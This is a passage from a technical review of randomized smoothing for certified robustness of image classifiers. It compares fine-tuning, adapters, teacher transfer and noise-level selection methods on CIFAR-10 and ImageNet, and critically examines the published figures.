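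They also removed parts of the method in turn, again at σ = 1.0, and tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Images in the ordinary loss | Adversarial loss | Clean accuracy, smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 54.4% | 28.1% | 0.633 |
| All | Only if all M pass | 52.4% | 31.2% | 0.726 |
| Selected | Only if all M pass | 48.1% | 32.5% | 0.784 |
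| Selected | Always | 11.2% | 10.2% | 0.374 |

The adversarial loss accounts for more of the gain than the selection does. Both lower clean accuracy, probably because the classifier loses accuracy on images that denoising often ruins and becomes more reliable on the others. Training failed in the last row, where the classifier seems to give nearly every image the same label. Its average radius is still 0.374 because the tenth of the images that belong to that class get radii close to the maximum.

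In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a ViT like the one Carlini and colleagues used. They certified 80.3 per cent of images at radius 0.25, 54.5 per cent at 0.75 and 39.9 per cent at 1.0. These results are 1 point higher than those of plain fine-tuning on denoised images at radius 0.25, and 4 to 6 points higher at the other two radii. At radius 1.5 they certified 23.5 per cent, below the 30.4 per cent of the best networks trained on noise.

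On ImageNet they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. They trained 0.9 million parameters, about 1 per cent of the classifier, and did not change the denoiser. Certified accuracy at radius 2 was 39.4 per cent, ten percentage points higher than Carlini and colleagues had reached with a classifier more than three times as large.

### Training on the noise that misleads the denoiser

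Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier, but they look for difficult noise instead of difficult changes to the denoised image. For each training image they

1. draw random noise ε, add it to the image and denoise the result;
2. compute the classifier's loss, and its gradient with respect to ε, which passes back through both the classifier and the denoiser;
3. change every value of ε by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss (0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, where the noise itself has a standard deviation of 1);
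4. denoise the image again with the altered noise, and train the classifier on the result with the correct label.

The classifier therefore trains on the denoiser's mistakes, whereas the adversarial images of Jang and colleagues need not resemble the denoiser's output. The method does not filter out images that no longer show their object. Hedayatnia and colleagues rely on a small step size to keep the content recognisable.

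On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 had a certified accuracy at radius 1.0 of 23.0 per cent without fine-tuning, 42.8 per cent after fine-tuning on randomly drawn noise, and 46.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the adversarial noise. At radius 0.25, both kinds of fine-tuning gave 69.6 per cent.

The next table shows the ImageNet results. All the methods use the same diffusion model, and each figure is for the best noise level at that radius.

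| Source | Classifier and fine-tuning | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT-large, none | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, none | 100 | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, random noise | 100 | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
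| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base, adversarial noise | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 images. The 95 per cent margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and the lead over random noise is one image at radius 2 and seven at radius 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues do not compare their method with FT-CADIS. On CIFAR-10, it certifies a larger share of images than FT-CADIS at radius 1.0 and a smaller share at radius 0.25, but it was tested with a much smaller classifier and on only 500 images, so the set-up could explain these differences.

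Plain fine-tuning on denoised images (fourth row) already raises certified accuracy at radius 2 from 30 to 39 per cent, about the same gain as FT-CADIS achieves over the unmodified BEiT-large. Much of the benefit of FT-CADIS on ImageNet may therefore come simply from training the classifier on denoised images.

The average certified radii that Hedayatnia and colleagues report are not comparable with those of other work, apparently because they averaged over only the correctly classified images. In their ImageNet experiment at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy starts at 79 per cent and falls to 56 per cent at radius 1.5, and 10,000 votes cannot certify a radius above about 1.6. An average that counts misclassified images as zero could therefore be at most 1.14, but they report 1.367.

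### What each certificate costs

Every vote requires a pass through both the diffusion model and the classifier, even after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy images per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 100,000 votes for one certificate therefore took about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level would take two weeks on a single processor.

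The method is slower on ImageNet because the diffusion model is eleven times as large. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. The 10,000 votes for one certificate take about eight minutes if that figure covers a whole batch, or about four hours if it covers a single noisy copy. Even at the faster speed, a prediction from 100 votes, without a certified radius, takes about five seconds.

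Jang and colleagues describe this computational burden as the main limitation of their method, and add that the method cannot help a customer who has no access to the classifier's weights. An owner who has access could instead drop the denoiser and train the classifier to handle noisy images directly, for example through small adapters. In FT-CADIS on ImageNet, the denoiser holds 552 million of the system's 639 million parameters, so removing it would greatly reduce the computation needed for each vote.

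## How can a pre-trained model be tuned cheaply to tolerate noise?

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on noisy copies of the target images can teach it to tolerate noise, and training less than 1 per cent of its weights may be enough. Certification then needs no denoiser, so each vote takes one pass through the classifier. As after any fine-tuning, the radii must be computed from a new count of the tuned model's votes.

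### Fine-tuning every weight on noisy images

The plain recipe applies the noise training of Cohen and colleagues to a pre-trained network.

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Each time a training image x comes up, add fresh Gaussian noise ε of that level.
3. Adjust all the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss −log s_y(x + ε), where s_y is the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives the correct label y.
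4. Smooth and certify the finished network with the same σ.

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Adapters*, explain why this loss tends to enlarge the radius. The goal is for F to label as many noisy copies correctly as possible, but a count of correct labels has no useful gradient. Training therefore works with the average score E[s_y] instead. Jensen's inequality gives

log E[s_y] ≥ E[log s_y],

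and the right-hand side is the average loss with its sign reversed. Lowering the loss thus raises a lower bound on the average score. The average score is only a stand-in for p_A, because a vote won with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one won with 0.99.

Adding noise takes almost no time, so training with noise takes about as long as ordinary training. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) trained four convolutional networks from scratch on noisy CIFAR-10 images in 3.1 to 4.8 hours each, on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning can be quicker. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) fine-tuned a vision Transformer (ViT) with 87 million weights for CIFAR-10 in about one hour on one processor, though they used denoised images.

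For a model of this size, storage may be a bigger problem than training time. The owner has to train and store a separate network for each combination of task and noise level σ. Ten tasks at three noise levels require 30 networks, which for a ViT with 86.6 million weights is 2.6 billion weights in total.

### Training a thousandth of the weights

PEFTSmoothing, the method of *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, keeps the same loss and the same noisy images but freezes most of the network. It starts from ViT-B/16, a standard vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, and trains one of three small sets of weights:

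- LoRA adds a correction to two of the matrices in each attention layer. A matrix W₀ of 768 by 768 becomes W₀ + BA, where B is 768 by 2 and A is 2 by 768. The correction has 3,072 numbers, against 589,824 in the full matrix.
- Prompt-tuning inserts 100 trainable vectors at every layer, next to the vectors that represent patches of the image.
- Adapters are small networks inside each layer, which compress the features to a few dimensions, apply a nonlinear function and expand them again.

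ImageNet gives the clearest comparison between them.

| Weights trained | Number | Share of the ViT | Certified accuracy, "σ = 0.5" | Certified accuracy, "σ = 1.0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.6 million | 100% | 62.4% | 34.7% |
| LoRA | 0.081 million | 0.09% | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| Prompts | 0.929 million | 1.1% | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Adapters | 3.39 million | 3.9% | 24.1% | 11.4% |

LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning while training a thousandth as many weights. How it compares with other methods is less clear. The columns of the published table are labelled by noise level, but the figures for earlier methods are certified accuracies at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. If the figures for PEFTSmoothing are accuracies at a smaller radius, the comparison makes it look better than it is. The diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues, at 71.1 and 54.3 per cent, scores higher than PEFTSmoothing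 in either case, but PEFTSmoothing's lead over the noise-trained network of Cohen and colleagues, at 49 and 37 per cent, might disappear.

The same table lists a "clean accuracy" of 3.9 per cent for the LoRA model that certifies 61.1 per cent of images. A smoothed classifier cannot certify more images correctly than it classifies correctly, so the 3.9 per cent is probably the accuracy of the base classifier, run once on images without noise. If so, the tuned network has nearly lost the ability to recognise ordinary photographs, and is useful only within the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image.

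The CIFAR-10 results are hard to believe. LoRA reaches 98.2 per cent in the column for 0.25 and 94.6 per cent in the column for 1.0, compared with 76.7 and 32.1 per cent for the diffusion denoiser. This is probably because the noise was added after the images were enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels, which makes it much easier to tolerate. If so, the radii would have to be divided by 7. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* does not state the image size at which it adds noise. But ImageNet photographs need no such enlargement, and on them the paper's results are worse than the denoiser's.

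The savings are also smaller than the parameter counts suggest. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* claims 1,000 times fewer trained weights than a diffusion denoiser and 10 times fewer than a convolutional one. For LoRA the ratios are about 650 and 7, while prompts and adapters need more weights than the convolutional denoiser. A user can also download a trained diffusion model instead of training one. Training time does not fall in proportion to the number of trained weights, because every step still runs the whole network forward and sends gradients back through most of it. LoRA mainly saves memory and storage. The 30 versions above would need only 2.4 million extra numbers, and if BA is added into W₀ after training, each vote takes the same amount of computation as before.

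A user would normally adapt the model to the target dataset and then tune it again for noise. In one experiment, a single round of parameter-efficient fine-tuning on noisy target images gave comparable certified accuracy, so tuning for noise need not be a separate step.

PEFTSmoothing also has a version for models that a customer can only query. A small decoder network produces a pattern to add to the image. The customer trains the decoder by making small random changes to all its weights and comparing the resulting losses. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, this version reached 83 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for a convolutional denoiser.

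The published formula computes the pattern from the clean image and then adds the noise. If certification follows that order, the radius applies to the image with the pattern on it. A small change to the original could also change the pattern, and so move the patterned image further than the attacker moved the original. Computing the pattern from each noisy copy avoids this problem, because the decoder is then the first part of F.

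### An adapter beside a frozen encoder

Deng and colleagues leave the encoder as it is and correct its features. A trainable adapter a receives the same noisy image, and the head classifies the sum of the two outputs:

F(x) = h(φ(x) + a(x)).

The adapter is meant to move the features of a noisy image back to the region that the head assigns to the image's class. The adapter and head are trained together on noisy images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a convolutional encoder, the adapter is a separate network made of the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. For a ViT, it is a set of LoRA-style corrections of rank 4. Deng and colleagues state that the method needs full access to the encoder φ. With a separate adapter, though, no gradient has to pass through φ, so a service that returns feature vectors should in principle be enough.

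On ImageNet, the adapter adds about 0.3 million weights to a large ViT of 304 million. The table gives certified accuracy at five radii.

| Method, with a large ViT | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, no retraining | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Certifying adapter | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% |

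The gain at radii of 1.0 and 1.5 is much larger than the sampling error of a 500-image test. The adapter may not account for all of it, because the ViTs in the first two rows were pre-trained differently. An encoder pre-trained on noisy images did better at radii of 2.0 and 3.0, with 41.5 and 27.5 per cent.

The CIFAR-10 results need the same caution as PEFTSmoothing's. With a ViT-B/16, Deng and colleagues report 97.1 per cent at radius 0.25 and 92.8 per cent at radius 1.0. They do not state the image size at which they add noise either, and another of their results suggests the noise was weak. An adapter trained at σ = 0.25 still reached 81.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 1.0, but only 0.2 per cent in the same test on ImageNet.

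In their other CIFAR-10 experiment, they added the ResNet-18 adapter to a ResNet-110 already trained on noise, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.0 to 62.0 per cent. Enlarging the images would not normally explain this gain, because ResNet-110 takes 32-pixel images. The adapter in its usual form is several times larger than the ResNet-110, so it could have learned to classify noisy images largely by itself. But the fine-tuned denoising systems described earlier reached only 40 to 47 per cent at that radius, some with much larger classifiers, so the 62.0 per cent remains unexplained.

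Each adapter suits one noise level. To cover several, Deng and colleagues train one adapter for each σ, add all their outputs to the encoder's features, and fine-tune the combination on mixed noise. This table shows ImageNet accuracy as the test noise varies.

| Adapter | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.25 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained at 0.5 | 55.7% | 65.5% | 0.2% |
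| Trained at 1.0 | 29.1% | 28.8% | 46.0% |
| One adapter, mixed noise | 55.3% | 55.1% | 16.3% |
| Three adapters combined | 73.3% | 62.8% | 41.7% |

Deng and colleagues recommend the combination when the noise level is unknown, but in randomised smoothing the defender adds the noise and always knows its level. The defender can therefore load the matching adapter, which averages 62.4 per cent over the three tests, against 59.3 per cent for the combination. The adapters are small enough that keeping all three is easy.

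### Learning from a certifiably robust teacher

Suppose an owner already has a network that tolerates noise and wants to move to a newer architecture. Certified Robustness Transfer, the method of Vaishnavi and colleagues, trains the new network (the student) to copy the old one (the teacher). Both receive the same noisy image and return a list of class probabilities, z_S for the student and z_T for the teacher. Training minimises the average distance between the lists,

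‖z_T(x + ε) − z_S(x + ε)‖₂,

and does not use the correct labels. The teacher adds only one forward pass to each step.

How fast the method looks depends on what it is compared with. The table gives training time and average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. SmoothMix adds adversarial perturbations to noise training to correct overconfident predictions. It was also used to train the teacher, a ResNet-110, which took 19 hours.

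| Student | Plain noise training | SmoothMix | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 4.6 hours, 0.474 | 45.2 hours, 0.516 | 4.8 hours, 0.558 |
| DLA | 3.1 hours, 0.521 | 35.6 hours, 0.551 | 3.5 hours, 0.554 |
| RegNetX | 3.1 hours, 0.487 | 15.4 hours, 0.538 | 3.4 hours, 0.564 |

Copying is about eight times faster than SmoothMix on average. It is slightly slower than plain noise training but gives a larger average certified radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) urges researchers to abandon this measure, but here certified accuracy supports the result. For example, RegNetX had higher certified accuracy with copying than with SmoothMix at every radius reported, including 59.4 per cent versus 56.4 per cent at 0.5.

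On ImageNet, students were less robust than the same models trained directly. The average certified radius was 12 to 17 per cent smaller, depending on the training method, for a ResNet-50 that copied a smaller ResNet-18, and 10 per cent smaller for a newer RegNetX that copied a ResNet-50. In all four cases the student was about as robust as its teacher, so the teacher's robustness seems to limit the student's.

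The teacher's certificates do not pass to the student. Vaishnavi and colleagues justify their loss with the inequality

E[s_S] ≥ −E[s_T − s_S],

where s_S and s_T are the two networks' scores for the correct label. This is true but guarantees very little. If the student matches the teacher perfectly, the inequality says only that its average score is at least 0. A more useful bound is E[s_S] ≥ E[s_T] − E|s_T − s_S|. With an average teacher score of 0.95 and an average gap of 0.03, the student's average score is at least 0.92.

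Training only makes this gap small on average over the training images, though, so it may still be large on a particular test image. The radius also depends on the student's votes, which the scores only approximate. Each student must therefore be smoothed separately and its own votes counted for every test image, as Vaishnavi and colleagues did.

The experiments also change only the architecture, not the dataset. Because the student copies class probabilities, the teacher must already be trained on the target classes. For a new task, the model's owner would first have to train a teacher on noisy images from that task. This can still take less time than SmoothMix. With a small ResNet-20 as teacher, training both networks took 10 hours instead of 19, though the student's average radius was 0.540 instead of 0.550.

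### Why the noise level cannot simply vary with the input

A clear photograph may keep its label under heavy noise, which allows a large radius, while a harder one is recognisable only under light noise, so the best σ varies between inputs. But the ordinary formula can't be used if σ is chosen separately for each input, because the theorem compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same noise, and an attacker who changes the image may also change σ.

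If the rule sets a different σ for each input, a certificate can be false, as an example with a single number as input shows. Suppose F returns A between −1 and 1, and B everywhere else. If the rule sets σ = 0.25 at x = 0, nearly every noisy copy gets label A, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.96. If the rule then sets σ = 2 at x = 0.1, only 38 per cent of the copies land between −1 and 1, so the vote returns B. The certificate at x = 0 is therefore false, because the label changes at a distance of 0.1, well within the radius.

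*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample of this kind to an early method that searched for the best σ at each input. One repair is to let σ vary only slowly and to shrink the radius accordingly. In high dimensions, σ has to vary very slowly. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the length of the noise vector is nearly always close to 388σ, with a spread of about 0.7σ. Raising σ by 1 per cent increases this length by about 3.9σ, so the two noise distributions hardly overlap and a worst-case F could label samples from them quite differently. According to *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), the benefit of varying σ under this repair was quite limited.

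A second repair is to store earlier inputs. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) stores every certified input with its ball. A new input that falls inside a stored ball gets the stored label, and its ball must stay within the stored one. If a new ball would overlap a stored ball with a different label, the method shrinks the new ball. Sun and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Wang and others that uses a similar scheme and combines pre-training and fine-tuning with a separate noise level for each sample.

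Storing the balls makes the certificates valid, but predictions then depend on the order of the queries, and the system cannot process inputs independently in parallel. An attacker who queries first could also make the system store a ball with a wrong label, and someone else's clean photograph inside that ball would receive the same label. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* reports no overlap between differently labelled balls in its experiments, but those inputs came from ordinary test sets.

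*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) describes the performance lost to such repairs as the price of soundness.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

Sun and colleagues prove that σ only has to be constant inside the certified ball. Their proof relies on a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ on Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability. This bound holds while the attacker stays where σ is constant, even if σ changes further away.

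Their system, Dual Randomised Smoothing, therefore uses two votes.

1. An estimator network looks at noisy copies of x and votes for one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its own noise level is fixed at 1.0, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
2. The classifier votes on the label using the chosen noise level, which gives a second radius R_c.
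3. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

If R_σ is 0.40 and R_c is 0.57, the result is 0.40. Either certificate may be false and their error rates add up, so Sun and colleagues give each vote half of α. This reduces the radius only slightly. At σ = 1.0, with 99 per cent of 100,000 votes for one label, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

The estimator's training targets come from certifying each training image at every candidate σ, with only 100 noisy copies, and converting each radius R into a probability proportional to e^R. For example, radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. Training therefore penalizes a wrong choice of σ more when that choice would reduce the radius more. The classifier is then fine-tuned on noise at the level the estimator picks.

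The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for systems that all use a diffusion denoiser. The cascade, from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, combines classifiers that each have a fixed noise level and keeps the largest σ at which it can certify the input.

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, no fine-tuning | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
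| Fixed σ = 1.0, no fine-tuning | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

A fixed σ of 0.5 is better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, although Sun and colleagues emphasise dual smoothing's lead over the cascade at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing can certify some images and a fixed σ of 0.5 can certify none, but a fixed σ of 1.0 certifies more than dual smoothing. An owner who knows which radius matters would therefore do better with one well-chosen σ.

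Certification took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ. Training took about 20 processor-hours for CIFAR-10 but nearly 6,000 for ImageNet, almost all of it spent finding the best σ for each training image. The theorem also allows a different classifier at each σ, so the estimator could choose among several small adapters on one frozen encoder.

The next table sets the methods side by side. In every row the certificate is for a vote.

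| Method | What the owner trains | Access needed | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on noisy images | All weights, once for each σ | The model's weights | The new network's vote at that σ |
| PEFTSmoothing | LoRA corrections, prompts or adapters, once for each σ | The model's weights | The tuned network's vote at that σ |
| PEFTSmoothing by query | A decoder that adds a pattern to the image | Queries to the model | The vote on the original image, if the noise comes before the pattern |
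| Certifying adapter | An adapter and the head | The encoder's weights, or perhaps only its features | The vote of encoder, adapter and head together |
| Certified Robustness Transfer | A whole new network | The teacher's class probabilities on noisy images | The student's vote, counted afresh |
| Stored balls | Nothing further | Queries to the classifier, and a record of past inputs | The classifier together with its record |
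| Dual Randomised Smoothing | A noise-level estimator and, optionally, the classifier | Queries, or the classifier's weights to fine-tune it | The label, within the smaller of two radii |

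## Does robustness learned in pre-training survive fine-tuning?

Robustness learned in pre-training can survive fine-tuning on clean images, but training all the weights often destroys it. An owner who fine-tunes a model on noisy images has to repeat that training for every new task. If the robustness survived, the owner of an encoder could train it on noise once, and each customer could adapt it with clean images and then certify the result.

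### Retraining the last layers, or all of them

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which layers make a network robust. They started from adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each network into 17 blocks. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on clean images, then did the same with the last two blocks, and so on. Retraining only the final blocks did not reduce accuracy under attack, and at first raised it slightly. Once they retrained more blocks, accuracy under attack dropped suddenly.

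If the robustness lies in the earlier layers, a new head on a frozen robust encoder should inherit it. The table shows results for heads trained on clean images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 5/255 for the ImageNet encoders.

| Encoder's training data | Target | Clean accuracy, ordinary encoder | Clean accuracy, robust encoder | Accuracy under attack, robust encoder |
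|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 17.7% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 71.4% | 58.5% | 15.9% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 80.2% | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 68.9% | 15.2% |

With an ordinary encoder, accuracy under attack was never above 0.05 per cent. The robust encoders passed on some robustness, but they lowered clean accuracy and gave much less robustness than direct training. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained directly on CIFAR-10 reached 53.1 per cent accuracy under the 5/255 attack. The frozen encoder is more attractive when the target dataset is small. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, it had the best average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and it needed about a third of the computation of adversarial fine-tuning.

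Fine-tuning all the weights would recover clean accuracy, but the network then loses its earlier robustness, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Shafahi and colleagues counter it with a penalty on changes to the features:

usual loss + λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖₂,

where φ₀ is the original robust encoder. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a negligible λ gave 89.1 per cent clean accuracy and 0.6 per cent under attack. With λ = 0.005 the figures were 79.4 and 17.6 per cent, so the network was as robust as with frozen features and seven points more accurate. The penalty compares the two encoders only on clean training images, though. It does not prove that their features also agree on nearby perturbed images.

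All of these figures come from 20-step gradient attacks, so none is a certified accuracy. Such attacks can overstate robustness, as one of the experiments shows. When Shafahi and colleagues put a deeper head, with five hidden layers, on an ordinary ImageNet encoder, the usual attack left 6.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, but a second attack with a different loss function reduced it to zero. They suspected that the first attack's loss function had become so flat that its gradients were useless.

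### Pre-training on a mixture of noise levels

Qiu and colleagues studied the same question using certificates. They pre-trained a ResNet-152 on small ImageNet images in three ways: on clean images, on images with noise of σ = 0.25, and on a mixture, with noise levels drawn at random from a set that included zero. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, normally for 100 passes through the data. They certified with 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. In this table, clean accuracy is the base classifier's, and certified accuracy is at radius 0.25.

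| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | All weights: clean | All weights: certified | Head only: clean | Head only: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% | 10.1% | 94.3% | 10.1% |
| Clean | σ = 0.25 | 77.6% | 69.4% | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| σ = 0.25 | Clean | 94.4% | 21.6% | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.25 | 83.1% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 72.6% |
| Mixture | Clean, one pass | 96.6% | 65.9% | 94.7% | 65.3% |
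| Mixture | Clean | 98.0% | 71.4% | 96.0% | 67.3% |

The third row shows forgetting most clearly. The encoder pre-trained at σ = 0.25 had useful features for noisy images, because a head trained on clean images reached 65.9 per cent. Training all the weights on those same clean images reduced this to 21.6 per cent.

After pre-training on the mixture, certified accuracy instead rose with more clean fine-tuning, from 65.9 per cent after one pass to 71.4 per cent. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the pre-training and fine-tuning images. An encoder that has only seen noisy images must change a lot to handle clean ones, which ruins its response to noise. An encoder pre-trained on the mixture already handles clean images, so it needs only small adjustments.

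The second row shows that an owner willing to fine-tune on noise hardly needs a robust encoder. Ordinary pre-training followed by noisy fine-tuning reached 69.4 per cent, only two points below the mixture, while noise training from scratch reached 59.3 per cent. The mixture's main benefits are practical. Customers never have to train on noise, they can smooth one set of weights at several noise levels, and the base classifier remains accurate on clean images when run without the vote.

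The mixture also does worse than noise training from scratch at larger radii. After one pass of clean fine-tuning, it certified 27.2 per cent of images at radius 0.75 and 16.9 per cent at 1.0, compared with 29.6 and 20.8 per cent for noise training from scratch at σ = 0.5.

On four smaller or more specialised datasets, the mixture had a bigger advantage over noisy fine-tuning. The comparison networks started from standard ImageNet weights, and the table reports their best result from three noise levels at each radius.

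| Target | Mixture, then clean: certified at 0.25 | Standard, then noisy: certified at 0.25 | Mixture, then clean: certified at 1.0 | Standard, then noisy: certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37 breeds) | 84.2% | 60.3% | 57.1% | 35.1% |
| Food101 (101 dishes) | 73.3% | 61.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| Flowers102 (102 species) | 74.4% | 68.7% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| DTD (47 textures) | 54.7% | 44.8% | 31.3% | 29.7% |

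A few thousand target images may be too few for a network to learn both the new classes and robustness to noise. But the network with standard weights may also have differed from the mixture-trained one in other ways, such as the type of normalisation, so the noise in pre-training may not explain the whole gap. Qiu and colleagues do not state the image size for these datasets, so the radii are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

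### Why batch normalisation makes forgetting worse

All these results depend on a change to the network. Qiu and colleagues replaced the standard ResNet's batch normalisation, which computes a mean and variance from a whole batch of images, with layer normalisation, which computes them from a single image. They compared four kinds of normalisation, each with mixture pre-training and clean fine-tuning.

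| Normalisation | Clean accuracy, base classifier | Clean accuracy, smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 98.3% | 18.1% | 12.3% |
| Instance | 97.6% | 83.9% | 66.3% |
| Group | 98.3% | 87.7% | 71.4% |
| Layer | 98.0% | 85.5% | 71.4% |

Testing only the base classifier on clean images would reveal no problem with batch normalisation. Instance and group normalisation, which compute their statistics from one image at a time, both kept most of the robustness.

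Qiu and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the change in batch statistics. Suppose a feature has mean 0, with variance 1 on clean images and 9 on noisy ones. In a pre-training batch that is half clean and half noisy, the variance is 5. The batch normalisation layer divides by √5, so the clean values come out with a standard deviation of 0.45. In a fine-tuning batch of clean images, the variance is 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1. The features of every clean image have therefore more than doubled, although no weight has changed. Fine-tuning then has to make large adjustments, which destroy the robustness. With layer normalisation, a clean image gives the same statistics in both stages.

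Batch normalisation could also contribute, because its stored averages describe clean images after fine-tuning. During certification, the network applies these averages to noisy images. In the example, the resulting values have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1.34 in pre-training. This mismatch would make the vote unreliable even if the weights had kept all their robustness. One could separate this effect from a loss of robustness in the weights by recomputing the averages on noisy target images, without changing any weights, and then certifying the network.

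Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the encoder must stay frozen, or nearly so. Qiu and colleagues reply that replacing batch normalisation is enough, since full fine-tuning then scored 71.4 per cent, against 67.3 per cent for frozen features. Their own results contradict the general claim, because the encoder pre-trained only at σ = 0.25 still fell to 21.6 per cent with layer normalisation, their default. The pre-training images also have to include clean ones.

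### The headline result and SmoothAdv

Qiu and colleagues report a headline certified accuracy of 80.1 per cent at radius 0.25, almost nine points above the 71.4 per cent in their grid. Both results supposedly come from mixture pre-training and clean fine-tuning. On clean images, the two base classifiers are equally accurate, but the smoothed classifiers reach 90.2 per cent for the headline result and 85.5 per cent for the other.

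Qiu and colleagues do not explain the gap. In another of their comparisons, the mixture reaches 77.6 per cent, and a network trained at σ = 0.25 in both stages reaches 78.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the grid. Both methods score about six points higher than in the grid, so those runs probably shared some setting that the grid runs did not, such as longer training. It is also unclear from the labels whether the 77.6 per cent run used noisy images in fine-tuning. The contrast between 21.6 and 71.4 per cent is safer evidence than the headline result because both figures come from the same grid.

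Qiu and colleagues also say that 80.1 per cent beats the best earlier result by 5.2 points. They credit the earlier result, 74.9 per cent, to SmoothAdv, the method from Salman, Yang and colleagues' *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). But that paper reports 80 per cent with pre-training, and 81 per cent with extra unlabelled images as well.

SmoothAdv is adversarial training aimed at the vote. For each training image x with label y, it searches within a small distance of x for the image x′ with the largest value of

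−log E[s_y(x′ + ε)],

where s_y is the network's score for the correct label and the average runs over a few noisy copies, at most eight during training. The network then trains on noisy copies of x′. Because the average is taken before the logarithm, the search looks for a point where the smoothed classifier as a whole does badly. Attacking the average loss of the individual copies had not worked well.

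The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first five rows report the best of several networks at each radius, while the last row uses one set of weights and reports the best of three noise levels.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training | 80% | 62% | 52% | 38% |
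| SmoothAdv with unlabelled images | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| SmoothAdv with both | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Mixture pre-training, headline result | 80.1% | 62.5% | 45.1% | 31.6% |

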